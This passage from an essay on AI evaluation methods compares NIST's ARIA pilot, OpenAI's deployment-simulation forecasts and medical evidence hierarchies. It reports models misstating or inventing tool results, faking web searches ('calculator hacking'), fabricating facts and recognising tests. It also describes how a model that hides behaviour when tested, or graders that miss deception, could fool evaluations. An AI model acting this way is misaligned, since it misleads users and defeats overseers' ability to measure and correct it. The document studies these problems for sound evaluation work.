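The comparison is fairer if it uses only the five questions that annotators answered for all three kinds of test. Averaging NIST's published scores for those questions gives these results:

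| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Red-teaming now gives a higher risk than field testing for every application, as it should if red-teamers are good at causing failures. The ranking still varies only in where the fixed prompts fall. They give the lowest risk for A and B and the highest for C.

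Application B scored highest in field testing because of the users' questionnaires, and that ranking depended on NIST's use of the median rather than the mean. The scores for the five questions were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which give a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field-testing score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below the red-teaming score.

Some questions also seem to have measured very little about the applications. On irrelevant information, annotators gave the three applications 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and 4.69 each in red teaming. Three different chatbots are unlikely to be so alike, so the wording or scaling of the question probably determined most of the score.

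Greenberg and colleagues also had small samples, with 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions for these three applications. Because they calculated no margins of error, they advise against using the scores to rank models.

The pilot could not have measured each method's bias even with a larger sample. Schwartz and colleagues planned the three tests to answer different questions: whether the application works as claimed, how many violations people can produce and under what conditions, and how often ordinary users encounter harmful or helpful information. A red-teaming score of 3.55 and a field-testing score of 4.29 could therefore both be right. Schwartz and colleagues also rejected evaluation against a "ground truth" as irrelevant for systems with so many uses, so there is no reference standard. Even the field test was staged, because participants did not have to eat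 the meal or take the trip.

NIST has continued with the approach, and in September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of such an evaluation. For measuring bias, the most useful addition would be a question that all three tests address and whose answer can be checked independently.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation has both a common question and something to check the answer against. The question is how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues answer it in five steps:

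1. They pick random points in real conversations with the current model and delete everything after the user's message.
2. The new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions marks each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
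5. After release, the same graders mark the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The method worked very well for one of the 20 behaviours, lying about tools, in which a model misstates or invents the results of a search or calculation. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 207. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have missed this threefold increase.

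Williams and colleagues tested the method retrospectively on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. For comparison, they used OpenAI's hard prompts, which cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so there were 27 predictions to make across the three releases about whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
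|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation has an advantage only for the larger changes, which matter more for release decisions. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change by that much, so a developer cannot tell whether a forecast belongs to the group with 92% accuracy or the one with 57%.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses in the top row concern extremism. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so they produced no prediction, which the study counted as wrong. It is fair to penalize a test that cannot detect a change, but without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference of only two cases.

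Both methods predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. When two tests can make the same mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How large the errors were

Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting its direction. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so even a crude method based on which behaviours are usually common would get a high correlation.

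A better comparison is with the assumption that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. We can apply the summaries of bias introduced earlier to real methods using the rates Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4. The errors include some random error as well as bias.

| Summary of the error | Simulation | No change | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine kinds of disallowed content* | | | |
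| Average logarithmic error | 0.39 | 0.49 | about 1.1 |
| Largest error | 3.5 times | 5 times | over 30 times |
| Wrong by more than a factor of 2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| *All 20 behaviours* | | | |
| Average logarithmic error | 0.56 | 0.59 | – |
| Largest error | 21 times | 5 times | – |
| Wrong by more than a factor of 2 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | – |

For disallowed content, the simulation does best on every row. Across all 20 behaviours, it is slightly better on average than assuming no change, but its largest error is much worse, so which method ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by average or largest error. The 21-fold error came from calculator hacking, the faked web searches described earlier. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, three times the rate under GPT-5.2. Someone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem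 was disappearing.

Williams and colleagues had planned a different test, which scores a forecast by how surprising the observed number of violations would be if the forecast were right. On this test, which gives more weight to common behaviours, the simulation beat the assumption of no change for 11 of 20 behaviours but had a slightly worse average score, so there was no evidence of an overall gain (P = 0.66). The simulation did worst against that assumption on fabricated facts. It forecast 127 per 100,000, but the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's rate had been 268.

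The same test favoured the simulation over the hard prompts, but the strength of the evidence changed during the study. The forecasts the researchers registered before GPT-5.4's release gave P = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which gave P = 0.006. They then corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, which raised P to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the final result as confirmation.

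The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage because failure rates on them do not translate directly into rates in ordinary traffic. The researchers made each forecast by fitting a line to the results of just three earlier models, with a separate line for each behaviour. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts, and the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. A developer with more past releases to fit might get better forecasts from the same prompts.

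These results are still direct evidence about two kinds of method on one frequency question, which is rare in AI testing, but they come from only three releases of one company's chatbot. The 60 forecasts are also not fully independent, because a fault in the simulation of one release can affect many of its 20 forecasts at once.

### The simulated environment and the choice of conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran a third test after release. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, using the same simulated environment as before. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then:

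forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / real rate)

The forecast and the replay rate use the same model and environment, so the first ratio reflects the switch from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's. The replay rate and the real rate use the same kind of conversations, so the second ratio reflects the difference in environment.

The two errors can partly cancel. If the forecast is 10, the replay rate 20 and the real rate 15, the older conversations halve the estimate and the environment raises it by a third. The forecast is then only a third too low, and improving the environment alone would make the forecast less accurate.

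For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference, but only later releases will show whether the fix removes the error.

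A realistic test environment is harder to build when the model uses tools. An AI agent working on software may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the response to each command. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, then had GPT-5.4 compare each real session with a simulated one and pick the real one. At first, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator gained access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of past commands and read-only network services.

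The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. A person or a different model might still detect the difference.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which conversations are used. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private logs, so the study also used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to older models. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent logs. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing. Outsiders could apply the same conversations to several companies' models, although nobody has yet checked how well the forecasts work for companies other than OpenAI.

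### Whether the simulation looked like a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could bias a simulation. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with traditional tests that included coding problems, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. They measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2.

| Measure of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
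|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests only | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. On the first measure, the detector mostly relied on obvious features of the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

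GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this comparison, which may be the easiest case, because a new model could notice that an older one had written the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts offer some reassurance, since mentioning a test was one of the 20 behaviours they covered. GPT-5.4 mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, and in 2.2 of every 100,000 after release.

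A simulation that does not look like a test can still be badly wrong, as calculator hacking shows. Realistic prompts remove one source of bias but do not fix errors in the tools or the grading.

### Errors shared with the reference standard

The forecasts may also be less accurate than they appear, because the real rates come from the same graders. When researchers judge a method against a reference standard, they observe:

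observed difference = method's error − reference standard's error

Comparing a pre-release forecast with the rate observed after release does not reveal any error they share. If a grader misses half of all violations both before and after release, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 can match the observed rate while the true rate is 40 per 100,000.

When a grader wrongly flags acceptable replies at the same rate in simulated and real use, a poor forecast looks better than it is. Suppose violations occur in 5 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 20 of every 100,000 real ones, so the simulation underestimates the real rate by a factor of four. If the grader also wrongly flags 50 acceptable replies per 100,000 in each case, the measured rates are 55 and 70, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.3.

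The most worrying case is a grader that catches a smaller share of violations from the new model than from the old one. If the true rate stays at 100 per 100,000 but the new model's reasoning is harder to follow, the grader might catch 40% of violations instead of 80%. The measured rate would then fall from 80 to 40 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use. The researchers would record a correct forecast of a large improvement even though the true rate hadn't changed.

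OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Using the same graders on both sides is a sensible way to isolate errors in the simulation, since changing graders would introduce another difference. However, the study therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts, which may differ from how well it predicts misbehaviour.

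The choice of traffic has a similar effect. The forecasts and the real rates leave out the same groups, such as business users, so close agreement between them is no evidence about those groups.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same weakness. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none, and the researchers concluded that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. If it cannot detect some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two audits will give matching results.

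For an independent check, people would grade some of the replies without seeing the AI grader's verdict. The flagged replies are easy to check because there are few of them, but finding the missed violations takes much more work. If the grader misses 20 violations in every 100,000 replies, people would have to read about 15,000 unflagged replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

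## Stegenga's objections to ranking kinds of method, and the alternatives

OpenAI's comparison measured the errors of two kinds of test on one question. The broader rankings of AI evidence that people have proposed are based on judgement rather than measured bias.

### Rankings proposed for AI

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a 2026 blog post from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the proposal most like a medical hierarchy. It sets out four tiers of evidence about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely.

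| Tier | Evidence | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Theoretical arguments | Cheap, and enough to make some people look further | Sceptics are not persuaded |
| 2 | Evaluations, from multiple-choice tests to experts questioning a model | Cheap, repeatable and comparable between models | Unclear link to real harm |
| 3 | Real-world uplift studies | Measure success in a real laboratory | Slow, expensive and soon out of date |
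| 4 (highest) | Actual attacks and near misses | The harm has happened or nearly happened | Hard to show that AI made the difference |

SecureBio orders the tiers by how convincing the evidence is, which depends on relevance as well as bias. It ranks uplift studies above benchmarks largely because laboratory work is closer to the threat than exam questions are. Cost is also a large part of the post's case for evaluations. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions.

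The top tier, incidents, is the furthest from a ranking by bias. Under Stegenga's definition, an incident would rank low because it has no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were already almost capable of an attack, so AI's contribution would be hard to prove. An incident would still be convincing because it is the outcome people fear.

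No one seems to have published a ranking of AI evaluation methods by measured bias. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) come close in *The Gold in Bias*. They compare AI testing today with medicine before the Oxford levels, and propose one ladder for internal validity and another for external validity. From lowest to highest, the rungs of the external ladder are simulations, benchmarks, tests in realistic settings, tests that use access to a model's internals, and long-term monitoring of real use. They order these by realism, transparency and duration, but don't measure how wrong each one tends to be. The existing measurements fit the ladder badly. OpenAI's simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than its benchmark of hard prompts did, although the simulation might deserve a higher rung because it was built from real conversations.

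*Model Medicine* (2026) grades individual findings by the setting they come from. A failure under adversarial testing counts as a "vulnerability", a failure in a limited trial release as a "provisional disorder", and a harmful failure in unrestricted use as a "confirmed disorder". These grades separate what a model can do from what it does in practice, so they sort claims rather than methods. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly recommends that claims about a model state the level at which the evidence was collected.

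### Ideal methods and actual studies

Stegenga's first objection is that the argument for putting randomised trials at the top applies to ideal trials, while doctors and regulators have to use real ones. His example is RECORD, a randomised trial that was a poor test of whether GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone was safe. The company ran it after smaller trials suggested that the drug caused heart disease. The main outcome combined all hospital admissions and deaths from any cardiovascular cause. Many of these probably had nothing to do with the drug, which made the two groups look more alike. The participants were also unusually healthy, with a heart attack rate about 40% that of comparable people.

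AI benchmarks vary in the same way. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked the same language models using several popular tests of social bias, and the rankings differed. A reader who knows only that a result came from a benchmark therefore has little reason to trust or distrust it.

One reply is that a ranking need not be about ideal studies. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) distinguishes four things people might mean by ranking method X above method Y.

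| Reading | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | Every X study is stronger than every Y study |
| Other things equal | An X study is stronger than any Y study that matches it in all other respects |
| Typically stronger | The typical X study is stronger than the typical Y study |
| Ideally stronger | The best practicable X study is stronger than the best practicable Y study |

Jerkert rejects the first reading because the quality of studies varies too much. The second reading, roughly the one Stegenga attacks, often makes no sense because very different methods have too little in common for other things to be equal. For instance, it is hard to say which 500-prompt benchmark would match a two-week red-team exercise in everything but method.

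The last two readings are more plausible, but they can give opposite rankings. Suppose that researchers knew how far five red-team exercises and five benchmarks had been from the truth:

| Method | Errors in five studies (invented) | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1.1, 1.3, 4, 6 and 10 times | 4 times | 1.1 times |
| Benchmarks | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 times | 3 times | 2 times |

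A typical benchmark is stronger here than a typical red-teaming exercise, but the best red-teaming is stronger than the best benchmarks. A regulator who receives a red-team report with few details should consider how strong a typical exercise is, while a company planning its own exercise can aim for the best kind.

So Stegenga's objection defeats the use of a ranking of ideal studies to judge ordinary ones, but it does not rule out a ranking of typical studies. Such a ranking is difficult to build for AI because it requires many studies with known errors. In medicine, Toews and colleagues found almost the same average results from trials and observational studies, which counts against ranking trials as typically stronger. As Jerkert points out, such averages are much weaker evidence about the best studies of each kind.

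### Outcomes that nobody thought to measure

A ranking that is good for one question may be wrong for another. Stegenga is most concerned about questions of harm, since medical trials are usually better at detecting benefits than harms. Jerkert thinks the important difference is whether researchers specified the outcome in advance. In a trial for a deadly disease, survival is a benefit and death is a harm, but counting one also counts the other, so the trial measures both equally well. Trials are weaker at finding side effects that nobody thought to look for.

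Stegenga's point about harms is no reason to demote AI trials that make harm the main outcome. In a study of whether a chatbot helps novices with virus-making skills, for example, the researchers define the dangerous outcome beforehand and look for it directly. His point does apply to the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI's A/B test did not measure sycophancy, but some expert testers with no fixed outcome to measure noticed that something was off.

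The usual reply is to make a separate ranking for each question, as the full Oxford table does. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, lists evaluations by what they measure, such as how likely a model is to behave in a certain way or how much it helps a user. But the number of rankings could grow quickly. For example, some medical hierarchies give the top rank to "n-of-1" trials, in which a single patient tries different treatments, for decisions about that patient, though these trials would be a poor guide to the average effect on everyone else.

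The strength of a single test also depends on how common the failure is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers 520 prompts that produce no harmful reply. This result provides 3.8 bits of evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, which reduces the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. It provides only 0.004 bits for a rate of 1 in 200,000 over 1 in 100,000, which is practically nothing. This weakness comes from chance rather than bias, so a ranking by bias would miss it.

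### Information lost in a ranking

A ranking of methods loses information, which Stegenga illustrates with temperatures. If one restaurant is at 20°C and another at 22°C, the temperatures show which is warmer, but they cannot be worked out from knowing only which is warmer. A ranking by average error, for example, would put OpenAI's simulation above a forecast of no change from the previous model, but it would not show that the gap was tiny or that the simulation's worst error was much larger.

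Rankings are sometimes better than scores because only the order is known, and scores would suggest a precision that does not exist. Rankings are also quick to use. Jerkert accepts that reading only randomised trials may be reasonable advice for a doctor with a few minutes to choose a treatment. He is less sympathetic to this approach when a team has months to assess the evidence, which is closer to the position of a regulator or a company deciding whether to release a model.

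The philosopher C. J. Blunt also argues in *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies* that strong evidence about a treatment's average effect may not be enough to decide whether to use it, because the treatment can help some patients and harm others. An AI trial that finds no average benefit for novices could likewise miss a large benefit for people with some training.

*The Exhaustiveness Problem* concerns methods that do not exist yet. A hierarchy with no place for them may leave out the best evidence. A category for "everything else" would probably be near the bottom, so even an excellent new method would start with a low rank. Deployment simulation is a recent example, since it belongs neither with ordinary benchmarks nor with field monitoring. Blunt acknowledges that regular revision would solve much of the problem, but then nobody could treat the top of the list as the best possible evidence.

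### When results conflict

According to Stegenga, hierarchies offer no way to combine different kinds of evidence. In practice, people tend to use the studies at the top and ignore the rest. He cites the Russo–Williamson thesis, which holds that establishing a cause in medicine requires both evidence that the treatment makes a difference and evidence of how it does so. The second kind often comes from laboratory research, which the usual hierarchies rank near the bottom.

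Jerkert quotes Alexander Mebius and Jeremy Howick, the best-known defender of hierarchies, as saying that if well-conducted trials and observational studies disagree, "it seems reasonable to side with the randomized study". This rule is sensible if both studies estimate the same quantity and nothing else is known about their faults.

The rule works badly for the virology benchmark and Active Site's laboratory trial because they measured different things. Anyone who accepted the trial's result and discarded the benchmark's would miss the more useful question of where knowledge is lost between the model's answer and the novice's laboratory work.

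Jerkert largely agrees with Stegenga that rankings do not help to combine evidence, but suggests they may still be useful for deciding what further research to do. For example, if the only evidence about a danger comes from a benchmark, a ranking of methods for answering questions about effects would be a reason to fund a trial.

### Poor studies at the top

Many randomised trials are poor. Stegenga cites a review of 107 trials of one medical intervention, in which it was unclear in 85% of the trials whether the allocation of patients had been concealed. In another set of 127 trials, the method of randomisation was reported for only 15%. By contrast, the first evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from large studies without randomisation.

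Stegenga concedes that bad trials alone do not refute a relative ranking, because the studies ranked below them could all be worse. He finds it extremely implausible that they all are, and the range in quality among AI trials suggests the same. SecureBio considers a trial with ten friends in a laboratory rented for a weekend hardly better than anecdotes, and thinks only Active Site's uplift study has been large enough. A small or badly designed trial can also give false reassurance if readers conclude there is no risk when the design could not have detected it.

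Borgerson (2009), in *Valuing Evidence*, goes further than Stegenga. She argues that the usual ranking does not follow even from the aim of reducing bias, because much of the protection in a good trial comes from features that other studies can share. For example, researchers could conceal allocation without randomising, by assigning patients according to whether their birthday is an odd or even date and not telling the enrolling doctors the rule. Blinding does not require randomisation either, and is usually impossible in randomised trials of exercise.

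Part of this argument applies to AI. Whether replies come from a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a sample of logs, graders can mark them without knowing which model wrote them, so favouritism by graders is no reason to rank one of these methods above another. However, Borgerson's example understates a practical advantage of randomisation, because doctors may work out a rule based on birthdays but cannot predict a properly concealed random sequence.

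Borgerson also requires anyone who defends a ranking by bias to find a bias that threatens every method in the ranking, then show that the top method alone controls it or consistently suffers less from it. This seems too strict, because avoiding a bias altogether is also an advantage. Evaluation awareness, for example, threatens benchmarks far more than it threatens the monitoring of real use. But she is right that this advantage does not settle the overall ranking, because monitoring has other biases, such as missing users and unreported harms.

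### Whether GRADE is still a hierarchy

GRADE, a medical system for rating evidence, is the main attempt to meet these objections. It starts trials at "high" and observational studies at "low", and reviewers can then change the level for reasons that include risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (evidence about somewhat different patients or outcomes), imprecision and selective publication.

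Stegenga thinks this gives up the original idea of a hierarchy, which was to rank methods by one property. GRADE uses several and then reduces the result to four levels. He argues that a scoring system could use the same properties and keep more of the information. GRADE also lets reviewers move a rating by only one or two levels for any one property. In a similar system for AI, red-teaming might start at "high". If the attacks could not have broken even an unsafe model, a clean result is no evidence of safety, but a two-level drop would still leave it at "low" rather than "very low".

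The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because considering several features is compatible with ranking methods by bias. Stegenga's own definition ranks methods by their potential for bias, and someone could estimate that potential from many features, just as a doctor estimates the risk of a heart attack from age, blood pressure and smoking. GRADE does go beyond bias, since it also considers imprecision, which is mostly random error.

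Jerkert replies that GRADE still contains a hierarchy, with trials above observational studies, and that it is best read as ranking trials as "typically stronger". On this reading, the starting level is a reasonable guess that reviewers revise as they learn more about a study. It is most useful when a report leaves out details, and it should hardly matter when reviewers know a great deal about the study. Stegenga objects that in GRADE the starting level still matters even then.

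*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to match AI requests with suitable models or parts of models, adapted GRADE to research on AI performance. Claims that one approach beats another started with a rating of "low" because the studies were observational and the researchers had chosen their own baselines. All of these claims ended at "low" or "very low". The final ratings may reflect weaknesses in the studies, or they may result from the low starting point.

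Howick's defence of hierarchies is similarly flexible. He thinks hierarchies work well in most cases, but recognises that doctors are rightly confident in some treatments that lack evidence from the top levels. He proposes weighing all sufficiently high-quality evidence together. Stegenga objects that Howick does not explain how to weigh it, or why medium-quality evidence should be left out. Howick's approach works well enough for existence questions in AI, because a dangerous reply that others can reproduce is high-quality evidence whichever method found it.

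People may also remember the list and forget the adjustments. In *Are hierarchies history?*, Blunt used Google search data to check whether GRADE had replaced simple hierarchies. Search interest in hierarchies had stayed fairly steady since 2004, and GRADE did not appear among the related searches. Search data is a rough guide to what doctors do, but readers of a published ranking of AI methods could easily forget its caveats in the same way.

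### Checking each study for bias

The main alternative is to assess each study separately. Medical researchers have developed dozens of quality assessment tools, some of which cover as many as 35 features. Stegenga describes one that scores a study by adding up the answers to 24 questions on matters such as randomisation, blinding and statistical analysis.

Two tools can score the same study differently because their designers choose which features to include and how to weight them. Suppose a red-team study states the number of attempts, uses independent testers and hides the model's identity from graders, but does not try the same attacks on a model known to be unsafe. A tool that gives one point for each feature would score the study 3 out of 4, or 75%, while one that gives three points for the missing check would score it 3 out of 6, or 50%. With a pass mark of 60%, the study would pass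 only on the first tool. People using the same tool can also disagree, as Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers did about benchmarks. Stegenga prefers these tools to hierarchies but warns against overestimating their rigour.

Reviewers can avoid arbitrary weights by not combining their ratings into a total score. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) describes how reviewers using the original Cochrane risk-of-bias tool rate six categories of bias separately as low, unclear or high risk, and justify each rating with evidence. Readers then have to decide which problems matter for their own question.

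A similar checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts might look like this, if the question is how often the model would misbehave across all ordinary use of ChatGPT:

| Possible bias | What is known | Likely direction | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative conversations | They leave out business accounts, temporary chats and people who did not share their data | Either | High |
| Unrealistic test environment | It was probably the main cause of a 21-fold error on faked web searches | Either, but far too low for this behaviour | High for tool use, lower otherwise |
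| Evaluation awareness | The model mentioned tests about as often in the simulation as in real use | Probably small | Low |
| Grading errors | The same AI graders marked the forecasts and the outcomes | Either | Unclear |
| Selective reporting | The researchers registered the forecasts in advance and disclosed a later correction | Either | Low |
| Conflict of interest | OpenAI tested its own model | Probably too low | Unclear |

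Others could reasonably disagree with some of these ratings. The first rating would also fall to "low" if the question covered only users whose conversations OpenAI can analyse. The checklist shows what to fix, unlike a position in a hierarchy.

A trial of AI users needs a different list, such as the one in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which groups its guidelines under construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical validity and transparency.

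Checklists also depend on what developers publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to state the qualifications of human graders, how much the graders agreed, and which model did any automatic grading. Without these details, the right rating for a bias is often "unclear", although publishing them does not remove the bias.

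### Combining methods with different errors

Another alternative is to use each method for the part of the problem it can measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes harm scenarios mathematically and uses test results to estimate their parameters. For now these are mainly benchmark results, but red-teaming, uplift studies and incident reports could also provide data.

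Suppose monitoring suggests that 50 people a year try to get a model's help with some dangerous project, red-teaming suggests that 40% of them would get past its safeguards, and a trial suggests that the help raises a person's chance of success by three percentage points. Then:

extra successes per year = 50 × 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.6

Ranking the three methods would be pointless here, because none of them can produce the numbers that the others provide. However, errors in their estimates multiply, so if each of the three estimates is twice the true figure, the result is eight times the true value.

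Researchers can also use several methods on the same question. As with repeated red-team campaigns, this helps most if the methods make different mistakes. A model that hides its behaviour whenever it recognises a test could pass both a benchmark and a red-team exercise, so adding field monitoring would probably help more than a second benchmark.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, combine evidence less formally. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven categories, including tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and records from operation, and matches them with different kinds of argument. This makes it easier to see which claim each piece of evidence supports. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a developer writing its own case has an incentive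 to judge it generously.

SecureBio and the co-author of the Active Site trial who wrote for METR both propose using expensive trials to check cheap benchmarks. Researchers would study the conversations from an uplift trial to see where the AI helped or misled people, then look for benchmark tasks on which models succeed and fail in the same places. If the match was good, they could run those tasks on every new model without repeating the trial each time. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they use antibody levels to predict protection from disease. The match might not hold for a later model, for example if the benchmark tasks were in its training data, so researchers would need to repeat the trial occasionally.

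### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also deals with how well developers carry out evaluations. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may use other methods instead. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

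The Code's safety chapter sets requirements for elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Developers who sign must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. They must also match their effort to what likely misusers could manage and to how people will use the model, which may involve giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

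Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. METR's outline of a company safety framework (2025), based largely on the Code, adds three scientific standards (internal validity, external validity and reproducibility), along with safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help developers meet those three standards.

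These requirements mostly target errors that make a model look safer than it is, which is sensible when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. None of them ranks one kind of method above another. A developer can skip external evaluation if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model has already been proven comparably safe. Under the second exemption, if earlier tests missed a danger in one model, a similar model could avoid the external evaluation that might have found it.
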